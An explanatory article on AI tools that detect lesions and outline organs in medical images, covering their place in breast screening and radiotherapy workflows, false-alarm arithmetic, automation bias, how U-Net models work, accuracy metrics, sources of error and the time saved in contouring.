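# AI lesion detection and organ segmentation in medical imaging: time saved, human review and responsibility for errors

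## What do detection and segmentation tools do, and where do they enter a clinician's work?

Medical imaging produces pictures of the inside of the body by X-ray, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A clinician, usually a radiologist, interprets them. Software has had a small part in that work since the 1990s. The US regulator cleared ImageChecker, the earliest radiology product on its list of AI devices, in 1998, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Current products mostly use neural networks, programs that learn from many images labelled by experts, and they do two different jobs. *Lesion detection* marks or scores places on an image that may show disease. *Segmentation* assigns each pixel of an image, or each voxel (a 3D pixel) of a scan, to a structure,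 which gives that structure's outline and volume.

Detection software looks for lesions and shows where they are, while segmentation software traces the edge of a structure already known to be there. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, issued guidance on detection software in 2022. Under the FDA's definitions, a program that finds liver lesions is a detection device, but one that segments the liver or measures an already identified tumour is not. A product can do both detection and segmentation. The FDA has a separate category, diagnostic software, for tools that also estimate how likely a lesion is to be cancer or identify its type or stage.

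### A mammogram and a radiotherapy plan

When a woman with no symptoms attends routine breast screening, a radiographer takes X-ray images of her breasts, called a mammogram, and she goes home. She very probably has no cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) take about 50 cancers per 10,000 examinations (0.5%) as typical of European programmes that screen every two years.

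In breast cancer screening, the software enters when the images are read. It scores the whole examination, marks suspicious places, or does both. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* divides programmes into single reading, mainly in the United States, and double reading elsewhere. In double reading, two clinicians read each examination and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. Some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which makes the second opinion less independent. The UK centre in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, pairs inexperienced readers with colleagues who have at least three years of practice, and a third reader decides when the two differ. If the readers recall a woman, she returns for more imaging and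 perhaps a biopsy. Otherwise she waits for her next invitation, and a cancer diagnosed before then is called an *interval cancer*.

A man with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer who is about to have radiotherapy first has a planning CT scan. On it, a radiation oncologist outlines the *target volume*, the tissue that the treatment should reach, and the *organs at risk*, nearby healthy organs whose dose must stay limited. In his case, these are the heart, the oesophagus, the spinal cord and the healthy lung. Each outline, called a *contour*, has to be drawn across many slices of the scan. Planners then work out beams that deliver the prescribed dose to the target and keep each organ below its limit. The UK's Society of Radiographers (SoR) describes manual contouring of organs at risk as slow and says that different observers produce different outlines. Segmentation software enters between the scan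 and the dose calculation, proposing contours that a clinician edits and accepts.

An oncologist reviewing a segmentation has a complete outline on the screen and can compare it with the anatomy slice by slice. If the outline around the oesophagus is too tight, the treatment plan protects too little of the oesophagus, but the oncologist can see the mistake. When detection software misses a cancer, the radiologist sees an ordinary-looking mammogram with no mark to correct.

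### Five places for the software in a reading

*Sorting the worklist* changes only the order of reading. The software analyses incoming examinations and moves suspicious ones up the queue. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for such tools allows them to flag time-sensitive images but not to give any other information from the analysis. The radiologist still reads every examination, so sorting may shorten some patients' wait for a result but doesn't save the radiologist time.

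With *marks during the reading*, or concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the software's marks while forming a judgement. Sossavi and colleagues call this a concurrent overlay, and in their scheme the software's output does not count as a vote. In the two studies of it that they reviewed, radiologists could call up heat maps and scores on demand. According to the official description of Overjet's Periapical Radiolucency Assist, which Innolitics reproduces from FDA records, this dental tool helps a dentist find dark areas around tooth roots but does not replace the dentist's complete review. Manufacturers typically describe concurrent reading in this way.

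With *marks after an unaided reading*, the clinician commits to a judgement before seeing what the software found. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) recommends this for trainees, who can then compare their own reasoning with the output instead of starting from it. It adds time, because the clinician consults the marks after a full reading. *From X-Rays to AI* gives an early example, QuantX, which the FDA authorised in 2017 as a "second reader" for breast MRI. Here "second reader" means a tool that a radiologist consults, while in breast screening it often means a substitute for a person.

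Software can replace one of the two readers in several ways. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two. In the first, the software counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first human reader, whether the decision is to recall the woman or not. In the second, it counts only when both find no reason for recall. Disagreements go to a second human reader in both versions. Sossavi and colleagues also describe a rule without arbitration, under which a woman is recalled if either the radiologist or the software gives a positive result. The Swedish trial MASAI used software to score each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

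Software can also add a reading without replacing one. In the GEMINI study, the two human readers and the arbitrator worked without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions displayed. The centre did this to find more cancers, and it took extra staff time.

In *autonomous reading*, the last arrangement, the software issues some results that no clinician reads. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each remaining examination, according to Vara, and each country decides whether to adopt the arrangement. Researchers had simulated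 the idea for years. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, software could take over 20% to 70% of examinations from human readers. Some designs also let the software recall women with very high scores without human approval.

The word "triage" has more than one meaning in this literature. In the FDA's current classification, it means reordering a queue of examinations, all of which a human will still read. In screening research, it usually means using a score to determine how many people read an examination, or whether anyone does. A hospital buying "triage software" needs to know which kind it is getting.

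Contouring fits this scheme only loosely. It resembles concurrent reading in that the oncologist normally sees the software's outline before drawing anything. In that workflow, nobody draws an unaided contour to compare with the software's.

### Why most alarms are false

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* measure how well a detection tool separates diseased cases from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool marks as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it marks as negative. Both depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the software flags a finding. Sensitivity is hard to interpret without specificity because lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people.

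Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer, slightly more than the typical European figure. Software with a sensitivity of 80% flags 48 of the 60 cancers and does not flag the other 12. If its specificity is 95%, it correctly passes 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women and wrongly flags the other 497.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
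| No cancer | 497 | 9,443 | 9,940 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that this woman has cancer, which neither sensitivity nor specificity gives directly. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased. Here it is 48 out of 545, or 8.8%, so more than nine flags in ten are false. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged cases that are truly healthy, is 9,443 out of 9,455, or 99.9%.

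The software is not bad at its job in this example. A flag raises a woman's chance of having cancer from 0.6% to 8.8%, almost fifteenfold. The false alarms pile up because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group exceeds a large fraction of a very small one. If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

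With the same sensitivity and specificity, true flags outnumber false ones only once *p* passes about 5.9%. In a clinic for women with symptoms where 20% had cancer, 80% of the flags would be right. For half the flags to be right in the screening population at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.5%.

A real product performs similarly to the invented one. Innolitics reproduces an FDA summary for a tool that sorts screening mammograms and flags 6.37% of examinations, with a sensitivity of 84.4%. Among the same 10,000 women, it would flag 637, of whom about 51 would have cancer, a positive predictive value of 8%. The summary adds that the flag rate compares well with the rate at which radiologists recall women. Because few screened women have cancer, most of those whom radiologists recall don't have it either.

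### Automation bias and the human in the loop

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a wrong automated suggestion, or to miss something the system failed to flag, when unaided judgement would have been right. Following a wrong suggestion is an *error of commission*, as when the software marks a harmless shadow and a radiologist recalls a woman whose examination they would otherwise have passed. Missing an unflagged finding is an *error of omission*, as when the software leaves a cancer unmarked and a radiologist who would otherwise have seen it moves on. According to Wu, an error of commission can happen when a trainee looks harder at a highlighted spot than they otherwise would and interprets what they see in a way that supports the algorithm's conclusion.

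The clause about unaided judgement matters because some cancers are nearly invisible on a mammogram, and a reader who misses an unmarked one might have missed it anyway. Researchers therefore cannot identify automation bias from a single case and have to compare readings made with and without the software. The opposite fault, *automation neglect*, is giving correct automated advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A radiologist who dismissed all 545 flags in the example would be right 497 times, which might explain how the habit forms.

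The usual safeguard against wrong outputs is a *human in the loop*, meaning that no output takes clinical effect until a reviewer has accepted it. This requirement does not specify how closely the reviewer must look. In the weakest form, the reviewer only signs off. Wu sketches a future radiologist who mainly oversees algorithms, corrects occasional errors and signs reports, but rejects this as too narrow a view of the profession. The Overjet description calls for a stronger form, a full review with the software's marks in view, though a label cannot ensure that dentists do this. An independent reading is stronger still, because the reader has not seen the output and so cannot be influenced by it. The first three readers at the GEMINI centre worked this way, but the senior readers who looked again saw the software's regions and could have been influenced by them.

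Autonomous reading falls outside the definition, even where a company offers supervision. Vara says its monitoring system tracks performance at each site and returns a site to full radiologist reading when signals leave set limits. It calls this the continuous human oversight that EU law will require, but the oversight is of the system, and no person accepts an individual woman's normal result before it goes out. The FDA's device centre made a similar distinction in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Mondaq's summary, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a function under continuous clinician supervision would be treated differently from one that acts entirely alone.

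### How many devices, and why hospitals want them

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of them in radiology, or 76%. The share was almost the same in February, when Eadicicco, in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a CNN report, gave 1,041 of 1,357. IntuitionLabs, counting by decision date, finds 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. MedTech Dive, using the March edition of the list, had 331 for 2025; counts for the same year vary slightly between editions because the FDA adds older devices late.

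These figures count authorisations and do not measure use or benefit. The FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, and the radiology total includes much besides detection and segmentation. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies provide scattered figures on actual use. Vara, for example, says that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its software, at over 250,000 examinations a month.

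Workload drives much of the demand for these tools. Double reading takes twice as many reading hours, and Sossavi and colleagues note that experienced readers are becoming scarce. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also cites a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Vara describes a shrinking workforce too, but it has a commercial interest because it sells a product meant to address the problem. In the United States, however, Eadicicco cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The radiologists she interviewed attributed the need for more radiologists to an ageing population and to doctors ordering more scans.

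## How does the software mark a lesion or outline an organ?

The software receives the planning CT of the man with lung cancer as a block of numbers. A CT of the chest and abdomen typically has several hundred slices of 512 by 512 voxels, or around 100 million voxels in total. Each voxel has a value for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. To outline his oesophagus, the software has to identify which voxels belong to it. It usually does this with a U-Net, a type of neural network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced for microscope images in *U-Net*. Most current contouring research and products are still based on 3D versions of this network, according to Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*.

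### From voxels to a mask

The oesophagus and the muscles around it absorb X-rays to a similar degree, so the network cannot identify the organ from the value of one voxel. It also has to use the nearby edges and the wider anatomy.

A whole scan rarely fits into the memory of a graphics processor, so the software works on one block at a time, for example 128 voxels along each side. The first layer slides small filters over the block. At each position, a filter multiplies a voxel and its immediate neighbours by a set of weights and adds up the results. One set of weights might give a large sum where soft tissue meets air, and another where a bright structure ends. Each filter produces a new block of values, called a *feature map*. nnU-Net, a widely used version of the U-Net, produces 32 feature maps in its first layer.

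Next, the network halves the resolution along each axis, applies more filters and usually doubles the number of feature maps. After five halvings, the block is four cells wide. If a voxel is 1.5 mm wide, each cell represents a cube of tissue nearly 5 cm wide. Values at this depth can reflect broad context, such as a position between the heart and the spine, but the cells are far too coarse to trace an oesophagus.

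The second half of the network restores the resolution by repeatedly doubling it. Enlarging a coarse map doesn't bring back the fine edges that the halvings removed, so the U-Net copies the feature maps of the same resolution from the first half and joins them to the enlarged ones. These *skip connections* let the next filters combine a structure's rough position with its exact edges. The U-Net is named for the U that its two halves form in a diagram.

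At full resolution, the last layer gives each voxel a score *a* for every structure, including the background, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of structure *k* = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ), summed over all structures *j*.

Suppose a voxel at the edge of the oesophagus scores 2 for oesophagus and 1 for background. If these are the only two labels, the scores convert to a 0.73 probability of oesophagus. The software gives each voxel its most probable label, and the voxels labelled as oesophagus form the *mask*. The edge of the mask is the contour on the oncologist's screen. nnU-Net covers the whole scan by moving its block half a block at a time. It combines the overlapping predictions, giving more weight to the centre of each block, where predictions are more accurate.

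In a finished mask, a voxel with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. Buchner and colleagues warn that a single outline can hide ambiguity and bias the person who reviews it. For patients who have had prostate surgery, they describe an experimental system that displays a 95% confidence band along with the outline, to show the oncologist where to check most carefully.

### Training on expert outlines

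The weights in the filters start as arbitrary numbers. During training, the network outlines scans that experts have already outlined, and a formula called the *loss function* turns the difference between the two outlines into a single number. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. nnU-Net makes 250,000 such adjustments by default. Its loss is the sum of cross-entropy and soft Dice, a common combination.

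For one voxel, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's label. For the voxel at the edge of the oesophagus, it is 0.31 if the expert included the voxel and 1.31 if the expert left it out. The training program averages cross-entropy over all voxels, so small organs have little effect on the average. In the head and neck scans used for *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018), organs ranged from about 65 mm³ for the cochlea, in the inner ear, to 1,400,000 mm³ for the brain. At 1.5 mm resolution, a cochlea fills about 19 voxels. If a block of a million voxels contained one cochlea, a network that labelled everything as background would miss it but still label 99.998% of the voxels correctly.

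Soft Dice counters this. The *Dice coefficient* measures the overlap between two outlines A and B:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of voxels in A, and |A∩B| is the number that lie in both. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Voxels that both outlines leave out don't enter the formula, so the network that labels everything as background scores 0 on the cochlea. For training, the loss has to change smoothly as the weights change, so soft Dice uses the probabilities instead of the finished mask. If *p* is a voxel's predicted probability and *g* is 1 inside the expert's outline and 0 outside it, then

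soft Dice loss = 1 − 2Σ*pg* / (Σ*p* + Σ*g*).

Neither part of this loss depends on what lies next to the organ. Ten wrong voxels beside a tumour increase the loss as much as ten on the far side of the organ, although the error beside the tumour can matter much more to the patient.

Expert outlines are slow to make, so they are scarce. Ronneberger and colleagues had only 30 training images for one task, and they randomly warped these to create plausible new shapes whose correct outlines they already knew. nnU-Net also rotates and blurs its training images and changes their brightness.

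### What nnU-Net and TotalSegmentator contributed

Before deep learning, commercial contouring tools relied on atlases, which are reference scans outlined by experts. The software deformed an atlas until it matched the new patient's scan, then transferred the outlines to that scan. This worked poorly when a large tumour or an operation had changed the patient's anatomy. Buchner and colleagues report that US regulators first cleared an atlas product in 2008 and a deep learning product in 2018, and that both kinds are still in routine use.

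About 12,000 studies had cited the U-Net by the time nnU-Net appeared, and many of them proposed changes to its design. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, argued that the settings around the network mattered more than such changes. They pointed to a 2019 kidney tumour competition with more than 100 entrants. The top 15 entries were all based on the 3D U-Net, but entries with the same type of network also appeared throughout the rest of the ranking.

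nnU-Net, short for "no new net", automates the settings. It measures properties of a dataset such as image size and voxel spacing, then applies fixed rules to choose the block size, the number of halvings and much else. Without manual tuning, it set a new best result on 29 of 49 structures in public competitions. A research group with outlined scans could now train a competitive model without a specialist to tune it.

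With TotalSegmentator, many groups no longer had to train their own model. Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022, *TotalSegmentator*) used nnU-Net to build the free model, which outlines 104 structures on CT, including individual ribs and vertebrae, and runs on a normal laptop. To produce outlines for 1,204 scans, they outlined the first five patients, trained a network on them, corrected its drafts for more patients, and repeated the cycle. The final model had a mean Dice of 0.943 on 65 test scans. The test outlines had also started as network drafts, so any error the human correctors missed would count as correct. The team argued that purely manual test outlines would differ systematically from the training outlines and so cause greater bias.

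The CT model does not outline target volumes. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) extended the approach to 80 structures on MRI.

### Correcting an outline with a click

An oncologist who disagrees with an outline from a tool like TotalSegmentator has to redraw it, often slice by slice. A *promptable* model produces a new outline when the user marks the image. Segment Anything, released in 2023 for ordinary photographs, made the idea popular, but it works in two dimensions. Its medical adaptation, MedSAM, needs a box around the organ on every slice. *Interactive Medical-SAM2 GUI* (2026) needs boxes only on the first and last slices, and the software fills in the slices between them. However, *SAMI3D-DW* (2026) points out that errors can build up across those slices, so the user still has to inspect and correct many of them.

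*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) turns a mark on one slice into a 3D outline of the whole structure. The user can click, scribble, draw a box or loosely circle the structure. If the outline spills into a neighbouring vessel, the user can place a negative mark on the vessel and the software redraws the 3D outline, in about 0.2 seconds or less for a small structure. The team trained the model with simulated users. A program compared the current outline with an expert's, picked a region where they differed, with larger regions more likely to be picked, and placed the next mark there.

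In a user study of 12 tumours, outlining a tumour took an average of 179 seconds with nnInteractive and 635 seconds by hand. Compared with a specialist's outlines, nnInteractive's had a median Dice score of 0.794 and a resident's had 0.842. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

There is little other evidence on tumours. *From Vision to Context* (2026), a review, found only two studies of interactive prompting for target volumes. In one, ten clicks raised the Dice score for throat tumours from 0.72 to 0.86. In the other, clinicians annotated three slices of head and neck tumours, and the Dice score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. *On The Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) stresses how heavily these models rely on the quality of the marks, so the outline also depends on how accurately the user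 places them.

Some newer models, such as VoxTell, take written instructions. VoxTell outlined lung tumours from phrases in radiology reports with a Dice of about 0.5. Buchner and colleagues tested it on their own scans of brain metastases, cancers that have spread to the brain. It outlined the metastases about as well as specialised models but could not add a safety margin around them, a basic step in radiotherapy. *SAMI3D-DW* cites feedback from customers of the company Deepwise in favour of keeping points and boxes for precise corrections, even when the first description is in words.

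*MISeg-Agent* (2026) automatically locates places where the outline is probably wrong, tries out corrective clicks and shows the results to a person, who approves or rejects them. The person spends less effort searching for errors and more on judging proposals, but still has to find any error the program missed.

### From an image to regions with scores

Some detectors start like a segmentation tool, with a network that gives every voxel a probability of belonging to a lesion. The software then drops the voxels with low values, joins the remaining voxels that touch into regions and gives each region a score, such as its highest probability. Other detectors predict boxes directly, each with its own score. Both methods produce a list of scored locations, and only those above the threshold appear as marks on the radiologist's screen.

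To study such a list, researchers calculate the share of lesions found and the number of false marks at every possible threshold. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) sets out the statistics for this method, known as FROC analysis. Figures from *NodMAISI* (2025) show the trade-off for 43 lung nodules smaller than 10 mm on clinical CT scans:

| False marks per scan, on average | Sensitivity | Nodules missed, out of 43 |
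|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.40 | 26 |
| 1/2 | 0.77 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

Finding the last four nodules raises the number of false marks from 100 to 400 per 100 scans. Other tasks are harder. On breast tomosynthesis, a kind of 3D mammogram, the higher-scoring of two models in *DBT-DINO* (2025) found 52% of lesions at one false mark per image volume and 75% at four.

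Developers often decide how many false marks are tolerable and set the threshold accordingly. *Anatomy-Decomposed Chest Computed Tomography (CT) Projections as Scalable Supervision for Bone Suppression* (2026), for instance, used two false marks per chest X-ray when comparing how well models found different groups of lesions. Choosing this number is a clinical judgement about how many false marks a radiologist should have to check for each extra lesion found. The same threshold may produce a different number of false marks at a hospital with different scanners or patients.

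Comparisons between detectors can mislead when their test groups contain different numbers of lesions. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) reports that its model found 75.6% of liver lesions, against 65.7% for an earlier model, but only 68.9% of its marks were correct, against 80.2%. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between sensitivity and precision, but warns that the two test groups differed. The number of false marks per case was almost the same, at 0.70 for the newer model and 0.73 for the earlier one. If both papers pooled their counts over all cases, these figures imply about 2 lesions per case in the newer test and 4.5 in the earlier one. The newer model's marks were probably correct less often because there were fewer lesions to find, which is also why most flags are false in a screening population.

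Counting voxels instead of lesions can also mislead researchers, as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. If a patient has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and three of 50 voxels each, software that marks only the large tumour finds 98.5% of the tumour voxels but misses three of the four tumours.

### Two outlines with the same Dice score

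Two outlines with the same Dice score can miss an organ's edge by very different distances. For example, an organ at risk might appear in one slice as a circle with a radius of 20 mm. One program draws the outline 1 mm too far in all the way round. Another draws it perfectly except on the side facing the tumour, where it cuts straight across and leaves out a piece up to 6.2 mm deep. Both outlines omit about 10% of the organ's area in that slice, so both have a Dice score of 0.95.

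An error of a millimetre spread evenly around the outline is probably harmless, since experts might differ by that much. Leaving out the strip of the organ nearest the tumour is dangerous because the treatment plan would not protect that strip. Two other measures distinguish between the two outlines.

*Surface Dice*, which Nikolov and colleagues introduced, is the share of the two borders that lies within a set tolerance of the other border. They set the tolerance for each organ from the distances between outlines by different oncologists, so that ordinary disagreement would not count as error. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest gap between the borders. For every point on each outline, one finds the distance *d* to the nearest point on the other outline, and takes the largest of these values:

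Hausdorff distance = max { maxₐ min_b *d*(a, b), max_b minₐ *d*(a, b) }.

| | 1 mm too small all round | Cut on the tumour side |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Surface Dice, 2 mm tolerance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Hausdorff distance | 1 mm | 6.2 mm |

Surface Dice works well here, but the score depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.9 mm instead of 2 mm, the harmless outline would score 0 and the dangerous one 0.77. Nikolov and colleagues designed the measure to estimate how much of a border someone would have to redraw, and a shallow error all the way round takes longer to fix than one deep cut. The Hausdorff distance is large for the deep cut, but one stray voxel far from the organ can also make it large. Many studies therefore report the 95th percentile of the distances. *A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026), for example,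 gives 5.20 mm for outlines physicians made with AI help and 8.01 mm for manual ones, with Dice scores of 0.902 and 0.857. Using the percentile excludes stray voxels, but it can also exclude a dangerous error that affects less than 5% of the border. None of these measures accounts for the tumour's position.

Dice also penalises the same border error more heavily in small structures. A 1 mm error all round lowers Dice to 0.95 for the 20 mm circle, but to 0.62 for a circle with a radius of 3 mm. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) therefore recommends averaging small and large structures separately, and adds that border measures can miss a hole inside a mask. Coarser resolution can also lower Dice. When Wasserthal and colleagues trained a version of TotalSegmentator on 3 mm voxels instead of 1.5 mm, Dice fell from 0.943 to 0.840, but the surface score, with a 3 mm tolerance,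 stayed at 0.966.

These differences show up in a recent test. *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a GE Healthcare prototype run on 50 patients with head and neck cancer at a hospital in Taiwan. Oncologists drew their own outlines for comparison and rated the software's from 1 (more than five minutes of editing) to 5 (usable without editing).

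| Structure | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.91 | 3.0 mm | 4.5 |
| Brainstem | 0.87 | 6.4 mm | 3.5 |
| Right lens | 0.76 | 2.3 mm | 4.6 |
| Optic chiasm | 0.44 | 5.2 mm | 2.4 |
| Mandible | 0.41 | 27.5 mm | 3.6 |

The lens had a lower Dice than the brainstem but a much better rating. The software's outline of the mandible barely matched the manual one, yet the oncologists hardly changed it, and the Dice between the unedited and edited outlines was 0.98. They may have used a different convention for where the mandible ends, or judged that the error would not affect the dose, since the protocol let them leave errors that did not matter clinically. Across all structures, only 4 of 28 correlations between the geometric scores and the ratings remained significant after statistical correction, so a high Dice is a poor guide to how much editing time an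 outline will save.

The test has limits. The same oncologist drew the reference outline, edited the software's outline and rated it, and two authors worked for GE Healthcare. The patients were treated between 2019 and 2021, so newer versions of the software may perform differently.

### Where the errors come from

Small lesions are hard to detect because they cover few voxels. A brain metastasis 5 mm wide spans about three voxels at 1.5 mm resolution, and after the network halves the resolution twice, it is smaller than a single grid cell. In *Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI* (2026), a detector's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.302 for large lesions and 0.105 for small ones. In a separate test on 97 patients, the project's combined model marked 256 regions that matched no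 known lesion. The researchers reviewed the 40 with the highest scores and judged that 23 were compact spots that resembled lesions, so a reviewer could not have dismissed them at a glance. Rare kinds of lesion are also a problem because the training scans may contain few examples or none, and warping or rotating those scans cannot add a disease that none of them contains.

Unusual anatomy causes errors too, and published scores may understate them. Wasserthal and colleagues excluded 40 scans in which the annotator could not make out certain structures, for instance because disease had distorted them. In the remaining scans, the model handled a transplanted kidney and a missing spleen, but it sometimes left out parts of the colon or mixed up neighbouring ribs and vertebrae. Such mistakes carry over into any software that uses the outlines. *AortaExplorer*, a tool that measures the body's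 main artery, failed on 8 of 215 public scans, in some cases because TotalSegmentator had not outlined the whole artery. Other failures came from missing contrast agent and corrupted images.

Images differ between hospitals and scanners, which can make the software less accurate. On 13 organs, TotalSegmentator had a Dice score of 0.932 on scans from its home hospital in Basel and 0.849 on a dataset from Vanderbilt University in the United States. The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because a network trained on the Vanderbilt data scored only 0.839 on the same dataset. The Vanderbilt scans may be harder to segment, or their reference outlines may be less consistent.

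A change of scanner seems to reduce accuracy less for large organs than for fine structures. *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI using variants of nnU-Net* tested three networks on 47 examinations from scanners not used in training. The two nnU-Net versions still outlined the liver with a Dice of 0.97. But the Dice of one of these versions fell from 0.83 to 0.76 on the portal vein, and that of the third network, which had a different design, fell from 0.65 to 0.51 on the hepatic veins. A change of manufacturer does not always lower accuracy. In *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification*, a study of pneumonia, the Dice was 0.829, 0.832 and 0.850 on scanners from three makers, although the groups were small and the researchers called the result preliminary.

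The last source of error is the experts who outline the training images, because the network learns their habits. In radiotherapy, the *clinical target volume* includes the visible tumour and tissue where cancer may have spread unseen. Scans don't show where this volume ends, so oncologists infer it from the stage of the disease, the usual routes of spread and earlier surgery. Buchner and colleagues report marked disagreement between radiotherapy centres.

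Disagreement between experts also distorts the scores. Suppose two experts each outline 100 voxels and agree on 80 of them. A model that outlines exactly those 80 has a Dice of 0.89 against either expert, 0.80 against everything that at least one of them included, and 1.00 against the part they share. *Whole anterior visual pathway segmentation from high-resolution MRI using artificial intelligence* used the widest of these references and therefore describes its scores as conservative. An incomplete reference can distort scores more. *SALT*, a model for outlining many structures at once, scored 0.758 for the brain on one dataset and 0.486 on another, where the annotators had outlined the brain in only one scan although part of it was visible in a second. The model outlined that part too, and the scoring counted it as an error. Problems with the reference also affect experiments on whether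 reviewers follow wrong advice, because the reference determines which advice counts as wrong.

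## How much time does automatic outlining save in radiotherapy?

In five recent studies, correcting software outlines of healthy organs took clinicians 5 to 45 minutes less per patient than drawing the organs by hand. Most of that variation seems to come from how long manual outlining took and which organs the software covered.

### A trial at five centres

The largest of these studies is *A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk*, published in *Nature Communications* in March 2026. At five centres, 37 physicians outlined 11 chest organs on CT scans of 500 patients. They drew 993 sets of outlines by hand and produced another 993 by correcting drafts from the program iCurveE. The manual sets took a median of 55.0 minutes and the corrected sets 10.0 minutes, a saving of 82%. The corrected outlines also had higher Dice scores and varied less between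 centres and between physicians.

The counts suggest that about two physicians outlined each scan by each method, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. The 55-minute baseline needs more caution because many clinics already use atlas software, which shortens the work. Physicians in the trial's manual arm used a brush tool and had no automatic segmentation, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah. In their review *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, Moran, Poole and Barrett (2025) report that deep learning also saves time compared with atlas software. Still, a clinic that already has an atlas should not expect to save 45 minutes.

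The paper describes the trial as observational. Niu, Guan and colleagues call it randomised in *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning-Based Auto-Segmentation Model for Organs at Risk*, a conference abstract apparently about the same trial. The difference could affect the timings because a physician who has already outlined a scan by hand will probably correct the software's version faster. Doing the two tasks in random order would offset that advantage.

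### Why the savings differ so much

Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025) also timed the outlining of chest organs in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, but on scans from an MR-linac, a treatment machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Two senior physicians in Munich drew nine organs by hand for 11 lung cancer patients and corrected software outlines for another 11. The median total time fell from 25.1 to 12.5 minutes, a saving of 50.3%.

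With software, the physicians in Munich and those in the five-centre trial took about the same time, 12.5 and 10.0 minutes respectively. By hand, the five-centre physicians took more than twice as long as those in Munich. That difference accounts for most of the gap between the 45 minutes saved in the five-centre trial and the 12.6 saved in Munich, although the organs and the type of scan also differed.

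Nearly all of the time saved in Munich came from the lungs. The planning system there had no automatic tool for lungs, so drawing each one took a median of more than six minutes, while correcting the software's outline took about half a minute. For the other seven organs, the difference in summed medians was only about a minute and a half. Correcting the software's outline of the oesophagus took 15 seconds longer than drawing one, although that difference could be due to chance. The times also exclude about three minutes for running the models and moving files, which included carrying the outlines to the planning system on a USB drive.

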